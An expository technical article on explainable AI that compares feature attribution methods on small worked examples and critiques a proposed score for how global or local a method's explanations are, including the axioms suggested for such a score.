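# Measuring how global or local a model explanation is

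## Feature attributions and the set of explanations a method produces

A modern machine-learning model, such as a deep neural network, computes its predictions from millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a prediction off those numbers. Explainable AI methods show what a trained model's predictions depend on, often by scoring the model's inputs. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

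A feature attribution method may list different important features for different patients. How much the lists differ depends partly on the method, since some methods compute new scores for every input and others produce one set of scores for everybody. In *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025) use the term globalness for how similar a method's explanations are across inputs. It is highest when all the explanations are identical. Their score for it, Wasserstein Globalness, measures how far a method's explanations are from an evenly scattered set. Several methods often do about equally well on the usual tests of whether explanations reflect the model, and Hill and colleagues argue that a user should then pick the most global one, much as one prefers the simpler of two models with similar accuracy.

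### Models, explainers and explanations

A model, for present purposes, is any function from inputs to predictions. Take a lender whose model scores loan applicants on two features, income and debt, each measured so that 0 is the average applicant:

score = 2 × income − max(0, debt)

Income raises the score at a steady rate. Above-average debt lowers the score, but debt below that level has no effect. Suppose there are four applicants: A (income 1, debt 1), B (1, −1), C (−1, 1) and D (−1, −1). Their scores are 1, 2, −3 and −2.

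An explainer is a method that takes a model and an input and returns an explanation. A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each feature a real number for its contribution to the output. For applicant A, one possible attribution is (2, −1), meaning that income counts for the applicant and debt counts against. A feature selection only marks each feature as relevant (1) or not (0). An explainer that marks every feature to which the score currently responds would return (1, 1) for A and (1, 0) for B, whose debt is too low to matter. An attribution can be any point in a continuous space with one dimension per feature, while a selection over two features has only four possible values. This difference matters when measuring distances between explanations.

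### Six attribution methods

*Gradient saliency* is the oldest of the methods that recur below. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each feature at the input being explained. This derivative measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in that feature. The paper drops the derivative's sign, but the lender example keeps it. The gradient is (2, −1) for applicants A and C, and (2, 0) for B and D.

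The gradient has a known blind spot. Suppose a model's output climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input plainly made a difference to the output. *Integrated Gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed with this example in view, starts from a reference input, a neutral point such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference input x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies by the distance travelled in each feature:

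attribution to feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′. In the flat example, the feature correctly gets an attribution of 1. Changing the reference input x′ changes the attributions, a complication discussed below.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much each feature changes the expected prediction. It then averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. The averaged contributions add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the average one.

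*LIME*, the method Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated with their flu patient, generates many variations on the input and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to these predictions, giving more weight to variations closer to the input. The simple model's coefficients are the attribution. A setting called the kernel width controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

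Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observed that a network's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results. For image models, they found that setting σ to 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking results, and that using more than 50 copies changed little.

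Unlike the other five, *SAGE* explains how much each feature reduces the model's prediction error over the whole dataset (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*). It too divides the credit by the Shapley rule, and it produces a single importance vector.

The table shows all of these except LIME for the lender, because LIME's output depends on how one samples the variations. Integrated Gradients uses the average applicant (0, 0) as its reference input. The SAGE column uses squared error and assumes that the applicants' true outcomes equal their scores. Each pair gives income first, then debt.

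| Applicant | Score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SmoothGrad, σ = 10 | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 1) | 1 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (2, −0.54) | (4, 0.25) |
| B (1, −1) | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (2, −0.46) | (4, 0.25) |
| C (−1, 1) | −3 | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, −0.5) | (2, −0.54) | (4, 0.25) |
| D (−1, −1) | −2 | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0.5) | (2, −0.46) | (4, 0.25) |

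The methods give different results even on a model this small. The gradient gives B's debt 0, because a slightly different debt would not change the output. SHAP gives it +0.5, because the four applicants lose half a point to debt on average and B loses none. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this kind. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two methods' explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order.

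### Local and global as a matter of degree

Textbooks and papers usually classify explainers as either local or global. Covert and colleagues make the ordinary distinction that a local method explains individual predictions, while a global one describes a feature's role across an entire dataset. By this definition, SAGE is global and the other five are local.

The bins are too coarse for SmoothGrad, which becomes less local as the noise level σ grows, with no particular value at which it turns from local to global. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, describes the plain gradient as "as local as possible" and SmoothGrad as slightly less precise in its locality. In the lender example, SmoothGrad's score for income is always 2, since the slope for income never changes. Its score for debt is minus the share of noisy copies that land above the average debt, where the penalty applies.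 With σ = 0.1, almost no copy crosses that line, so A and B get −1 and 0, the same scores as from the plain gradient. With σ = 1 they get −0.84 and −0.16, and with σ = 10 they get −0.54 and −0.46. The gap between the two explanations shrinks from 1 to 0.68 to 0.08 because wide noise makes the two applicants' neighbourhoods overlap almost completely, so the method averages over nearly the same points for both.

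LIME's kernel width similarly controls how local its explanations are. With a narrow kernel, LIME fits the model's behaviour close to the input, while a wide kernel gives distant variations more weight in the fit.

How much the explanations vary depends on the model as well as the method. Suppose the lender simplified its formula to 2 × income − debt, with no threshold. The gradient, the most local of the methods, would then be (2, −1) for every applicant, so the whole dataset would have one explanation. SHAP would still give four different explanations. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, SHAP's attribution is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, and the four applicants are at different distances. So the label "local" doesn't settle how much a method's explanations will vary, and one has to run the method to find out.

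### The explanation distribution

Hill and colleagues define the explanation distribution as the collection of attributions that one explainer produces for one model across every input in a dataset, with each attribution weighted by how often it occurs. Each attribution is a vector, so the distribution is a cloud of points in a space with one axis per feature. For the lender's original model, the gradient's distribution has two points, (2, −1) and (2, 0), each with half the weight. Integrated Gradients has four points, each with a quarter of the weight. SAGE has all its weight on (4, 0.25). The shapes of the clouds are comparable, but the scales of the columns are not, because SAGE measures reductions in error and the others measure points of score or rates of change.

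At one extreme, every input gets the same explanation, so the set of explanations is a single point. At the other, explanations vary from input to input and are spread evenly over the space of possible explanations. In feature selection with two features, for example, an evenly spread explainer returns each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) for a quarter of the inputs. Attributions are real numbers with no upper limit, and nothing can be spread evenly over an infinite space, so defining an even spread for them requires first choosing a bounded region.

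Real explainers fall in between. Hill and colleagues took explanations for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and plotted them after reducing the vectors to two dimensions. SmoothGrad's explanations contract towards a single point as σ rises, while SAGE's all lie at one point to begin with.

The explanation distribution does not record which input each explanation belongs to. If a faulty explainer swapped the gradients of A and B, so that debt appeared irrelevant for A and harmful for B, the cloud would look the same. An explainer that returned (1, 1) for every applicant, without using the model, would produce a perfectly global cloud. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with a related quantity, the sensitivity of an explanation to small changes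 in the input, which is minimised by a constant explanation that the paper calls vacuous. Any measure computed from the cloud alone therefore needs to be paired with one that checks the explanations against the model.

### Faithfulness

That companion is faithfulness, or how well an explanation reflects what the model does. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, stresses that faithfulness is separate from whether an explanation looks sensible to a person, since an odd-looking explanation may accurately describe a flawed model. The review sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use. Hill and colleagues use three.

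Two of them, which Hill and colleagues take from *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021), test the ranking of the features. Inclusion AUC starts with every feature masked, reveals them in order of importance according to the explanation, and tracks how often the model's decision matches its decision on the full input. The metric is the area under the resulting curve (AUC). A high score is good, because a faithful explanation ranks first the features that are enough to restore the decision. Exclusion AUC starts from the full input and masks the most important features first. Here a low score is good, because the decisions should quickly stop matching the original ones.

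Suppose the lender approves any score above zero, and masking a feature means replacing it with its average value, 0. With everything masked, the score is 0 and the model refuses everyone, which matches its real decisions for C and D only. Revealing income first makes all four decisions match, while revealing debt first adds no matches. An explainer that ranks income first therefore has an inclusion AUC of 0.875 and an exclusion AUC of 0.625, and these values are swapped for one that ranks debt first. All five explainers in the table rank income first by size of attribution score for every applicant, so they tie on both metrics, although their clouds range from four points to one. Ties like this led Hill and colleagues to look for a further criterion.

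Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that an image with its key pixels masked may look unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's output may change for that reason alone. A bad score can therefore come from the explainer, the model or the masking, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

The third metric, infidelity, comes from Yeh and colleagues and uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. It treats the attribution φ as a forecast. If the input x changes by some random amount I, the attribution implies a certain change in the output, and infidelity is the average squared gap between that forecast and what the model really does:

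infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation. If applicant A's debt falls by 2, from 1 to −1, the score rises by 1. The plain gradient predicts a rise of 2, for a squared error of 1, while SmoothGrad with σ = 10 predicts 1.08, for a squared error of less than 0.01. If the debt falls by only 0.5, the gradient's prediction is exact and SmoothGrad's squared error is about 0.05. Whether the more global explanation is also the more faithful one thus depends on the size of the changes, which whoever computes the metric chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that as changes to single features shrink towards zero, the explanation with the least infidelity approaches the plain gradient.

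## What it can mean to call an explanation global

Researchers use "global" for at least four different properties of an explanation, and a method can be global in one sense and local in another.

Hill and colleagues mean likeness across inputs, and this is all that their score measures.

Other researchers call an explanation global if it stays correct for inputs other than the one it was made for. The gradient for applicant A, (2, −1), is also right for C and for anyone else with above-average debt, but it is wrong for B. Researchers measure this property by counting the inputs that a rule applies to, or by finding how far one can move from the original input before the explanation fails. This property and likeness can each occur without the other. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or large savings. For applicants with both, "the income was high enough" and "the savings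 were large enough" are both correct. An explainer that picked one of these at random would give varied explanations, each of which holds for all of these applicants. Conversely, the explainer that returns (1, 1) for every applicant gives identical explanations but is wrong about B and D.

Yeh and colleagues, following Marco Ancona and colleagues, call an attribution global if it gives the change in output that a feature accounts for. They call it local if it gives only the output's sensitivity to the feature, which must be multiplied by the input to estimate a change. By this definition, the gradient is local, and the gradient multiplied by the input is global. Integrated Gradients is also global, because it multiplies the average gradient by the distance from the reference input. The test for this property is whether the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input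 and at the reference.

Finally, "global" can describe the data that a method draws on. SHAP compares each applicant with the average over the whole dataset, so replacing the other applicants would change A's explanation even if A and the model stayed the same. Neighbourhood SHAP, a variant, restricts the comparison to similar inputs. The gradient doesn't depend on the other applicants at all. Whether a method is global in this sense follows from its definition, so no score is needed. People also call SHAP global because they often combine its attributions over many inputs into one ranking. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) lists SHAP as local or global depending on whether the attributions are combined.

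### A linear model with two correct explainers

These meanings disagree even for a model as simple as f = 2x₁ + x₂, where each feature is either −1 or 1 and the four possible inputs are equally common. In the table, Integrated Gradients uses (0, 0) as its reference input, and SAGE uses squared error, with true outcomes taken to equal the model's outputs.

| Explainer | Explanations of the four inputs | Alike across inputs? | Correct at the other inputs? | Gives whole contributions to the output? | Draws on the whole dataset? |
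|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) every time | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | No | No | Yes | No |
| SHAP | The same four | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAGE | (4, 1) every time | Yes | Describes the dataset, not single inputs | No, contributions to accuracy | Yes |

The gradient is fully global in Hill and colleagues' sense and local in Yeh and colleagues' sense, while the reverse is true of Integrated Gradients. Both describe the model correctly, since the gradient exactly predicts the effect of any change to any input and the Integrated Gradients attributions add up exactly to the output. Anyone who knows the input can convert one into the other by multiplying or dividing, so both contain the same information about the model.

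The gradient and Integrated Gradients differ in globalness because they measure different effects. The gradient gives the effect of one more unit of x₁, which is the same for every input. Integrated Gradients gives the effect of having this value of x₁ instead of 0, which is +2 for some inputs and −2 for others. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two kinds of attribution separately for this reason. Hill and colleagues put both on one scale, so some of the differences they find may come from what the methods measure rather than from how simply the methods describe the model.

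A globalness score depends on the explainer, the model and the dataset together, so the gradient is not always more global than Integrated Gradients. If the model is f = x₁ × x₂ and everything else stays the same, the gradient is (x₂, x₁), which takes four different values. Integrated Gradients splits the product equally between the features, so it gives only two explanations, (0.5, 0.5) when the signs match and (−0.5, −0.5) when they don't. If every input in the dataset were (1, 1), both methods would be fully global for both models.

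### Why one might want global explanations

Hill and colleagues' case for globalness has three premises:

1. An explainer is an approximation of the model.
2. The more varied its explanations of a dataset, the more complex the approximation.
3. When two approximations are equally faithful, the simpler one is better.

Together they support using globalness as a tie-breaker, which is narrower than a general preference for global explanations. Hill and colleagues describe the fully global explainer as a theoretical upper bound and "not a prescriptive expectation" for every domain.

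Only some explainers approximate the model. An attribution is a list of numbers, so it approximates a model only if some rule turns those numbers into predictions. For Integrated Gradients, the rule is to add the attributions to the model's output at the reference input. The gradient also has such a rule, at least for small changes, and LIME fits an approximate model directly. SAGE has no such rule, since it gives (4, 1) for both 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂, which give different predictions on every input. The premise that an explainer approximates the model therefore fails for SAGE, which always gets the highest possible globalness score.

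The link between variety and complexity holds for gradients, because each distinct gradient is a separate linear formula, and a description with one formula is simpler than a description with twenty. The link fails for Integrated Gradients on the linear model. Those explanations all follow the rule (2x₁, x₂), which has the same two constants as the gradient, and they take four different values because the four inputs differ. Variety can also understate complexity. Suppose one model's gradient switches between two values at a single debt threshold, and another's switches back and forth between the same two values at a hundred thresholds. If each value covers half the applicants in both models, the explanation distributions are identical, but the second pattern takes far longer to describe.

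The preference for simplicity comes from model selection, and Hill and colleagues cite Vladimir Vapnik's textbook on statistical learning theory for it. A complex model may fit the noise in its training data and then do badly on new data, which is a good reason to prefer a simpler one. This reason mostly doesn't apply to explainers, because they can query the model any number of times and its outputs usually contain no noise. (Methods that rely on random sampling, such as LIME, do have some.) If simplicity is a virtue in an explainer, it is probably because it saves the reader effort.

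An applicant who sees one explanation doesn't benefit just because other applicants received similar ones, since her own is no shorter or easier to read. She benefits only if she knows that her explanation applies to other people too, because she could then use it to advise a friend. A loan officer who reads hundreds of explanations has more to gain, since she can learn a few patterns and recognise them. An auditor may be worse off. In the lender example, SmoothGrad with wide noise gives A and B nearly equal scores for debt, which hides that a small change in B's debt has no effect.

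I know of no substitute for testing this on people, and Hill and colleagues ran no user experiments. The evidence on attributions in general isn't encouraging. Fel (2024) reports in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution methods for image models revealed biases in simpler scenarios but did little to help users understand a model in complex ones. That result doesn't distinguish global methods from local ones.

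### The older idea of breadth

Hill and colleagues also draw on work outside machine learning. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo discusses a preference for explanations with "breadth", and the philosophers Petri Ylikoski and Jaakko Kuorikoski list "degree of integration" as one of the things that make an explanation powerful. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, summarise both ideas as how generally applicable an explanation is. They add that these writers assume the explanations are true, since breadth would be of little value in a false one.

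An explanation is broad in this sense if it is correct in many cases, whereas a globalness score measures how alike many explanations are. Hill and colleagues connect the two by arguing that each explanation from a highly global explainer accounts for more of the data. This follows if the explanations are faithful, because when two inputs share an explanation that is correct for both, the explanation of either one is also correct for the other. This is the best defence of using globalness to break ties between explainers, but it requires the tied explainers to be good. Two explainers can also tie because they are equally bad, or because their errors fall on different inputs and average out.

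This condition doesn't hold in Hill and colleagues' synthetic data, which form two clusters with a different feature separating the classes in each. SAGE gives every point the same explanation, so it can't identify the right feature in both clusters. Integrated Gradients, which has very low globalness, picks the right feature most often. The best explainer here is the one whose explanations vary about as much as the correct ones do.

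### Measures that resemble globalness

Several existing measures have names or aims that suggest they measure globalness. The table applies five of them to f = 2x₁ + x₂, for which the gradient gives one explanation and Integrated Gradients gives four. For MeGe, we assume that retraining on slightly different data produces the model 2.2x₁ + 0.9x₂.

| Measure | What it compares | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
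|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an attribution | Features within one explanation | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Feature mutual information | Original inputs and the features used to explain them | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Max-sensitivity, radius 0.1 | Explanations of an input and its close neighbours | 0 | 0.2 |
| MeGe | Explanations of one input from retrained models | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Input Contrastivity | Explanations of different inputs, counted as same or different | 0 | 1 |

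The entropy measure comes from Umang Bhatt and colleagues. As Pereira and colleagues describe it, it is the Shannon entropy of each feature's share of the total attribution. It is 0 when one feature has all the attribution and reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of the number of features, when all have equal shares. In the linear model, x₁ has two thirds of the attribution and x₂ one third for every input, with any of the explainers. This measure is usually called complexity, but Hill and colleagues also call globalness a complexity measure. The two can give opposite results, since an explainer that gives all features equal weight on every input has the highest possible complexity by Bhatt's measure and the lowest by Hill's.

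To measure breadth directly, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez divide an explainer into a feature extractor, which turns the raw input X into features Z, and a method that explains the prediction in terms of Z. They measure simplicity and breadth by the mutual information I(X, Z), or how much Z reveals about X. It is low when many inputs share the same extracted features, as when exact incomes are replaced with "low" and "high". They also measure I(Z, Y), or how much the features still reveal about the target Y, which should stay high. In the linear model, the gradient and Integrated Gradients both use the raw features, which distinguish four equally likely inputs, so I(X, Z) is 2 bits for each. I(X, Z) cannot distinguish the two methods because they differ only in what they do after feature extraction.

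A low value isn't always good either. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested LIME on a decision tree that identifies which of twelve copyists wrote a passage of a twelfth-century Bible. With the original features, I(X, Z) was 8.80. Overwriting three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value reduced it to 3.70, and LIME then gave incorrect results for the passage they examined. Sorting each feature into a few ranges reduced it further, to 0.92, but LIME's explanation agreed better with the tree's true rules than it had with the overwritten features.

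Another of their measures, effective complexity, is closer to what the philosophers mean by breadth. It is the smallest number of top-ranked features that must be held fixed to keep the expected error below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. In the linear model, fixing x₁ and letting x₂ vary gives an expected squared error of 2. With a tolerance of 3, fixing x₁ is enough, and the explanation covers both inputs that share that value of x₁. With a tolerance of 1, both features must be fixed, and the explanation covers a single input.

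Stability measures do compare explanations of different inputs, but only of inputs that lie close together. Yeh and colleagues' max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r of the input:

max-sensitivity = max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖

The gradient of a linear model does not change within a radius r of an input. The Integrated Gradients explanation changes by at most 2r, which is 0.2 at a radius of 0.1, but the explanations of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are about 4.5 apart. So an explainer can be stable around each input and still give very different explanations across a dataset.

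MeGe, short for mean generalizability, compares explanations across models. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, split the data into several parts and train one model without each part. For each image they compare the explanation from the model that never saw it with the explanations from models that did, and keep the pairs in which both models classify the image correctly. The score is

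MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the paired explanations)

so 1 means that retraining changes nothing. In the linear example, retraining moves each explanation by about 0.22 under both explainers, and the score is 0.82 for both. An explainer that ignored the model and simply traced the edges in each image would score a perfect 1.

Fel and colleagues wanted to measure how many inputs an explanation holds for. They considered comparing explanations of different images directly, much as a globalness score does, but rejected the idea because an object's position varies between photographs. If a model recognises pandas by the dark fur around the eyes, a panda on the left and a panda on the right give very different heatmaps, even though the evidence is the same. Two heatmaps can also highlight the same pixels while the model responds to different things there. This is a serious problem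 for pixel-level globalness on image data, but much less so for tables, where a column means the same thing in every row. Comparing explanations of the same image across retrained models avoids this problem but introduces another. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that different models may learn different but equally valid reasons for a prediction, so disagreement between their explanations is not necessarily a fault in the explainer.

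### Coverage and diversity in the evaluation literature

Dembinsky and colleagues' review, whose database search ended in January 2025, has no group of metrics equivalent to Wasserstein Globalness. Its closest headings mean other things.

In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues list Coverage as one of seven desirable properties of an explainer, and define it as providing some explanation for every input or output. By this definition, the gradient of a differentiable model has full coverage, however narrowly each explanation applies. They chose the definition because they found earlier ones vague, including one that counted how many cases a single explanation covers. They use the number of inputs per rule as a sign of brevity instead.

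Diversity is considered a merit of counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. For example, if a refused applicant receives three suggestions, they should differ from one another. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez similarly treat variety among the examples that illustrate one prediction as a sign of integration, the philosophical virtue that Hill and colleagues cite in favour of uniformity. The two uses are compatible because varied examples within one explanation help it cover more cases, whereas Hill and colleagues compare explanations of different inputs.

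The nearest match is Input Contrastivity, the share of inputs or pairs of inputs that receive different explanations. It ignores how far apart explanations are, so two that differ only in the third decimal place count as fully different. It also rewards variety, on the grounds that an explanation should be specific to its case, so it would rank Integrated Gradients above the gradient on the linear model. Hill and colleagues' tie-breaker would reverse that order. Both explainers are exactly right about this model, so neither ranking is much evidence of quality.

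Another entry comes close if we take its formula literally. Dembinsky and colleagues restate Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's measure as the mutual information between the input and the explanation, with lower values better. For a deterministic explainer with finitely many explanations, this equals the entropy of the explanation distribution. The gradient would get 0 bits and Integrated Gradients 2 bits. The entropy depends on how many explanations there are and how evenly they occur, but again not on how far apart they are.

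Dembinsky and colleagues considered one more measure of variety across a dataset, Feature Diversity, but left it out. It is the fraction of different features that counterfactuals change over the whole dataset. They called it a purely statistical property and saw no clear reason why a higher or lower value should indicate a better explanation. The same objection applies to globalness, and the complexity argument answers it only for explainers that are already faithful and whose variety reflects a more complicated account of the model.

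## Six properties proposed for a globalness score

Before proposing a score, Hill and colleagues listed six properties that any measure of globalness should have. In the table, G is the score and μ (mu) is an explanation distribution. U is the baseline distribution, which represents fully local explanations and has a score of zero. δ (delta) is the distribution of an explainer that gives every input the same explanation. P and Q are any two explanation distributions, and λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1.

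| Property | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 Non-negativity | G(μ) ≥ 0 | No explainer scores below zero |
| P2 Continuity | If μₙ → μ, then G(μₙ) → G(μ) | Similar distributions get similar scores |
| P3 Convexity | G(λP + (1−λ)Q) ≤ λG(P) + (1−λ)G(Q) | A mixture scores no higher than the weighted average of its parts |
| P4 Fully local | G(μ) = 0 exactly when μ, once centred, equals U | Only the baseline distribution scores zero |
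| P5 Fully global | For some δ, G(δ) ≥ G(μ) for every μ | Nothing beats a constant explanation |
| P6 Selective invariance | G(φ(μ)) = G(μ) for every distance-preserving map φ; G(ψ(μ)) ≠ G(μ) for some one-to-one map ψ | Only changes to the distances between explanations should matter |

Here φ(μ) is the distribution obtained by applying the map φ to every explanation. Centring means subtracting the average attribution from each attribution, and it does not apply to selections.

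### Non-negativity and continuity

P1 is a weak requirement on its own. If a score has a lowest possible value, adding a large enough constant makes it non-negative without changing the order of the explainers. P1 matters mainly in combination with P4, which determines what scores zero.

The arrow between distributions in P2 stands for weak convergence, meaning that the average of every bounded, continuous function of the explanations approaches its average under μ. Hill and colleagues want this property because a user only has a sample of explanations, and a large sample's score should be close to that of the full distribution. Input Contrastivity, which counts explanations only as same or different, fails P2. If half the applicants get (2, −1) and the other half get (2, −1 + ε), the distribution converges to a single explanation as ε approaches zero, but the score doesn't change until ε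 is exactly zero.

P2 is harder to defend when a few explanations are extreme. Suppose one input in n gets an attribution n² units away from the explanation that all the others share. As n grows, the distribution converges weakly to a constant explanation, so the score has to approach its maximum, even though the average distance from the shared explanation grows as n. Hill and colleagues rule out this case by assuming that all explanations lie in a bounded region.

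### Convexity

Pooling two groups of inputs produces a mixture of their explanation distributions. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples has one branch for applicants with above-average debt and another for everyone else. The gradient is (2, −1) for everyone at the first branch and (2, 0) for everyone at the second, so each branch alone has the highest possible score. P3 requires that the pooled applicants score no higher than the average of the two branches' scores. This fits the idea of spread, because pooling keeps the differences within each group and may add differences between the groups. Hill and colleagues note that convexity is a common requirement for measures related to diversity.

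P3 is stricter than necessary for breaking ties. Suppose P scores 0, Q scores 1 and their equal mixture scores 0.5, which P3 allows. Taking the square root of every score keeps the explainers in the same order but raises the mixture's score to 0.71, which violates P3. Someone who only wants to know which of two explainers is more global could settle for a weaker rule, that a mixture never scores higher than its higher-scoring part.

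### Invariance under distance-preserving maps

Hill and colleagues reason that globalness is about how spread out explanations are, which depends on the distances between them. Maps that preserve these distances, called isometries, should therefore not change the score. For attributions with ordinary Euclidean distance, the isometries are shifts, rotations, reflections and their combinations. For example, adding 1 to debt's attribution in every explanation keeps the lender's two gradient explanations exactly 1 apart. For selections, the default distance is the Hamming distance, which is the number of features that two explanations mark differently. Reversing the mark for debt in every explanation preserves this distance.

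The user may choose another distance, which changes the maps that P6 covers. If only the order of the features matters, Hill and colleagues suggest the Kendall tau distance, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings put in opposite orders. Both of the lender's gradient explanations rank income first, so the distance between them becomes 0 and the gradient counts as fully global. P6 does not determine which distance is right.

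The second half of P6 is very weak because it requires only a single map that changes the score, and it doesn't specify whether the score should rise or fall when explanations move apart.

### The top of the scale

P5 follows from P3, P6 and continuity. Any distribution over finitely many explanations is a mixture of constant ones. For example, the lender's gradient is half "always (2, −1)" and half "always (2, 0)". An isometry can turn any constant explanation into any other, by shifting attributions or reversing some of the marks in selections. P6 therefore gives all constant explanations the same score, and P3 prevents any mixture of them from scoring higher. Continuity extends the argument to distributions with infinitely many explanations. P3, P5 and P6 all express the idea of spread, and none needs a baseline.

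However, P5 allows other distributions to tie with a constant explanation. Consider a score for selections over income and debt that takes the largest of these three numbers:

- half the gap between the share of inputs with income marked relevant and the share with it marked irrelevant
- the same for debt
- the gap between the share of inputs whose two marks agree and the share whose marks differ

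This score has all six properties. The gaps vary continuously and are convex, and they are all zero only when the four possible selections are equally common. Reversing marks or swapping the features leaves the largest gap unchanged. An explainer that always returns (1, 1) scores 1, the maximum. But an explainer that returns (0, 0) for half the inputs and (1, 1) for the other half also scores 1 because its two marks always agree, even though the two explanations differ on both features.

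So P5 should be strict. A top score should mean that every input has the same explanation, and a non-strict P5 doesn't guarantee this.

### The bottom of the scale

P4 needs a baseline distribution, and how much of a convention this is depends on the kind of explanation.

For selections, P3 and P6 already imply that the baseline, the uniform distribution, has the lowest score. Any distribution of selections over two features, income and debt, has four versions: the original, one with the income marks reversed, one with the debt marks reversed and one with both reversed. All four have the same score by P6. Mixing them in equal parts makes each of the four possible selections equally common, and by P3 this uniform mixture scores no higher than the original. P4 adds only that the lowest score is zero and that no other distribution has it.

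Attributions have no such natural lowest point, because one can always spread them out further, so someone has to decide how much spread counts as fully local. By default, Hill and colleagues use a uniform distribution over a ball and set its radius from the explanations being compared.

This choice creates a contradiction within the list. Suppose there is one feature and the baseline is uniform from −1 to 1. The uniform distributions from −2 to 0 and from 0 to 2 both match the baseline after centring, so by P4 both score zero. Their equal mixture is uniform from −2 to 2. It scores at most zero by P3 and at least zero by P1, so it scores zero. But it is twice as wide as the baseline, and under P4 only distributions that match the baseline after centring can score zero. So no score can have P1, P3 and P4 together when attributions can be of any size. This includes Wasserstein Globalness, although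 Hill and colleagues state a theorem that it has all six properties.

One fix is to require P3 only when the two distributions have the same average explanation. P5 would then no longer follow from P3 and P6, so it would have to be a separate requirement. Another fix is to allow only explanations inside the baseline's ball, which excludes the shifted copies. Selections need no fix because there is no centring.

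### Shannon entropy

Two familiar quantities look like ready-made globalness scores. The first is Shannon entropy, which for explanations x with probabilities p(x) is

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

It is 0 for a constant explanation and largest when all possible explanations are equally common, so a globalness score based on it would have to reverse its scale.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses an older division of diversity into three components: variety (how many groups there are), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the groups are). Entropy responds to variety and balance but not to disparity.

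### f-divergences

The second candidate is an f-divergence, which compares the explanation distribution with the baseline directly. If u(x) is the baseline's probability for explanation x, then

D = Σ u(x) f(p(x)/u(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For attributions, an integral over densities replaces the sum. Two choices of f give well-known measures:

- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, with f(t) = t log t, equals Σ p(x) log(p(x)/u(x)).
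- Total variation, with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, equals ½ Σ |p(x) − u(x)|.

The formula compares the two probabilities at each explanation separately and then adds up the results. *Unbalanced Optimal Transport, from Theory to Numerics* (2022) notes that these divergences therefore ignore how close one position is to another.

The table applies the candidates to selections over two features, using base-2 logarithms. The average distance is the mean Hamming distance between the explanations of two randomly chosen inputs.

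| Explanations | Average distance | Entropy | KL from uniform | Total variation from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) every time | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0) and (0, 1), half each | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) and (1, 1), half each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| All four, a quarter each | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

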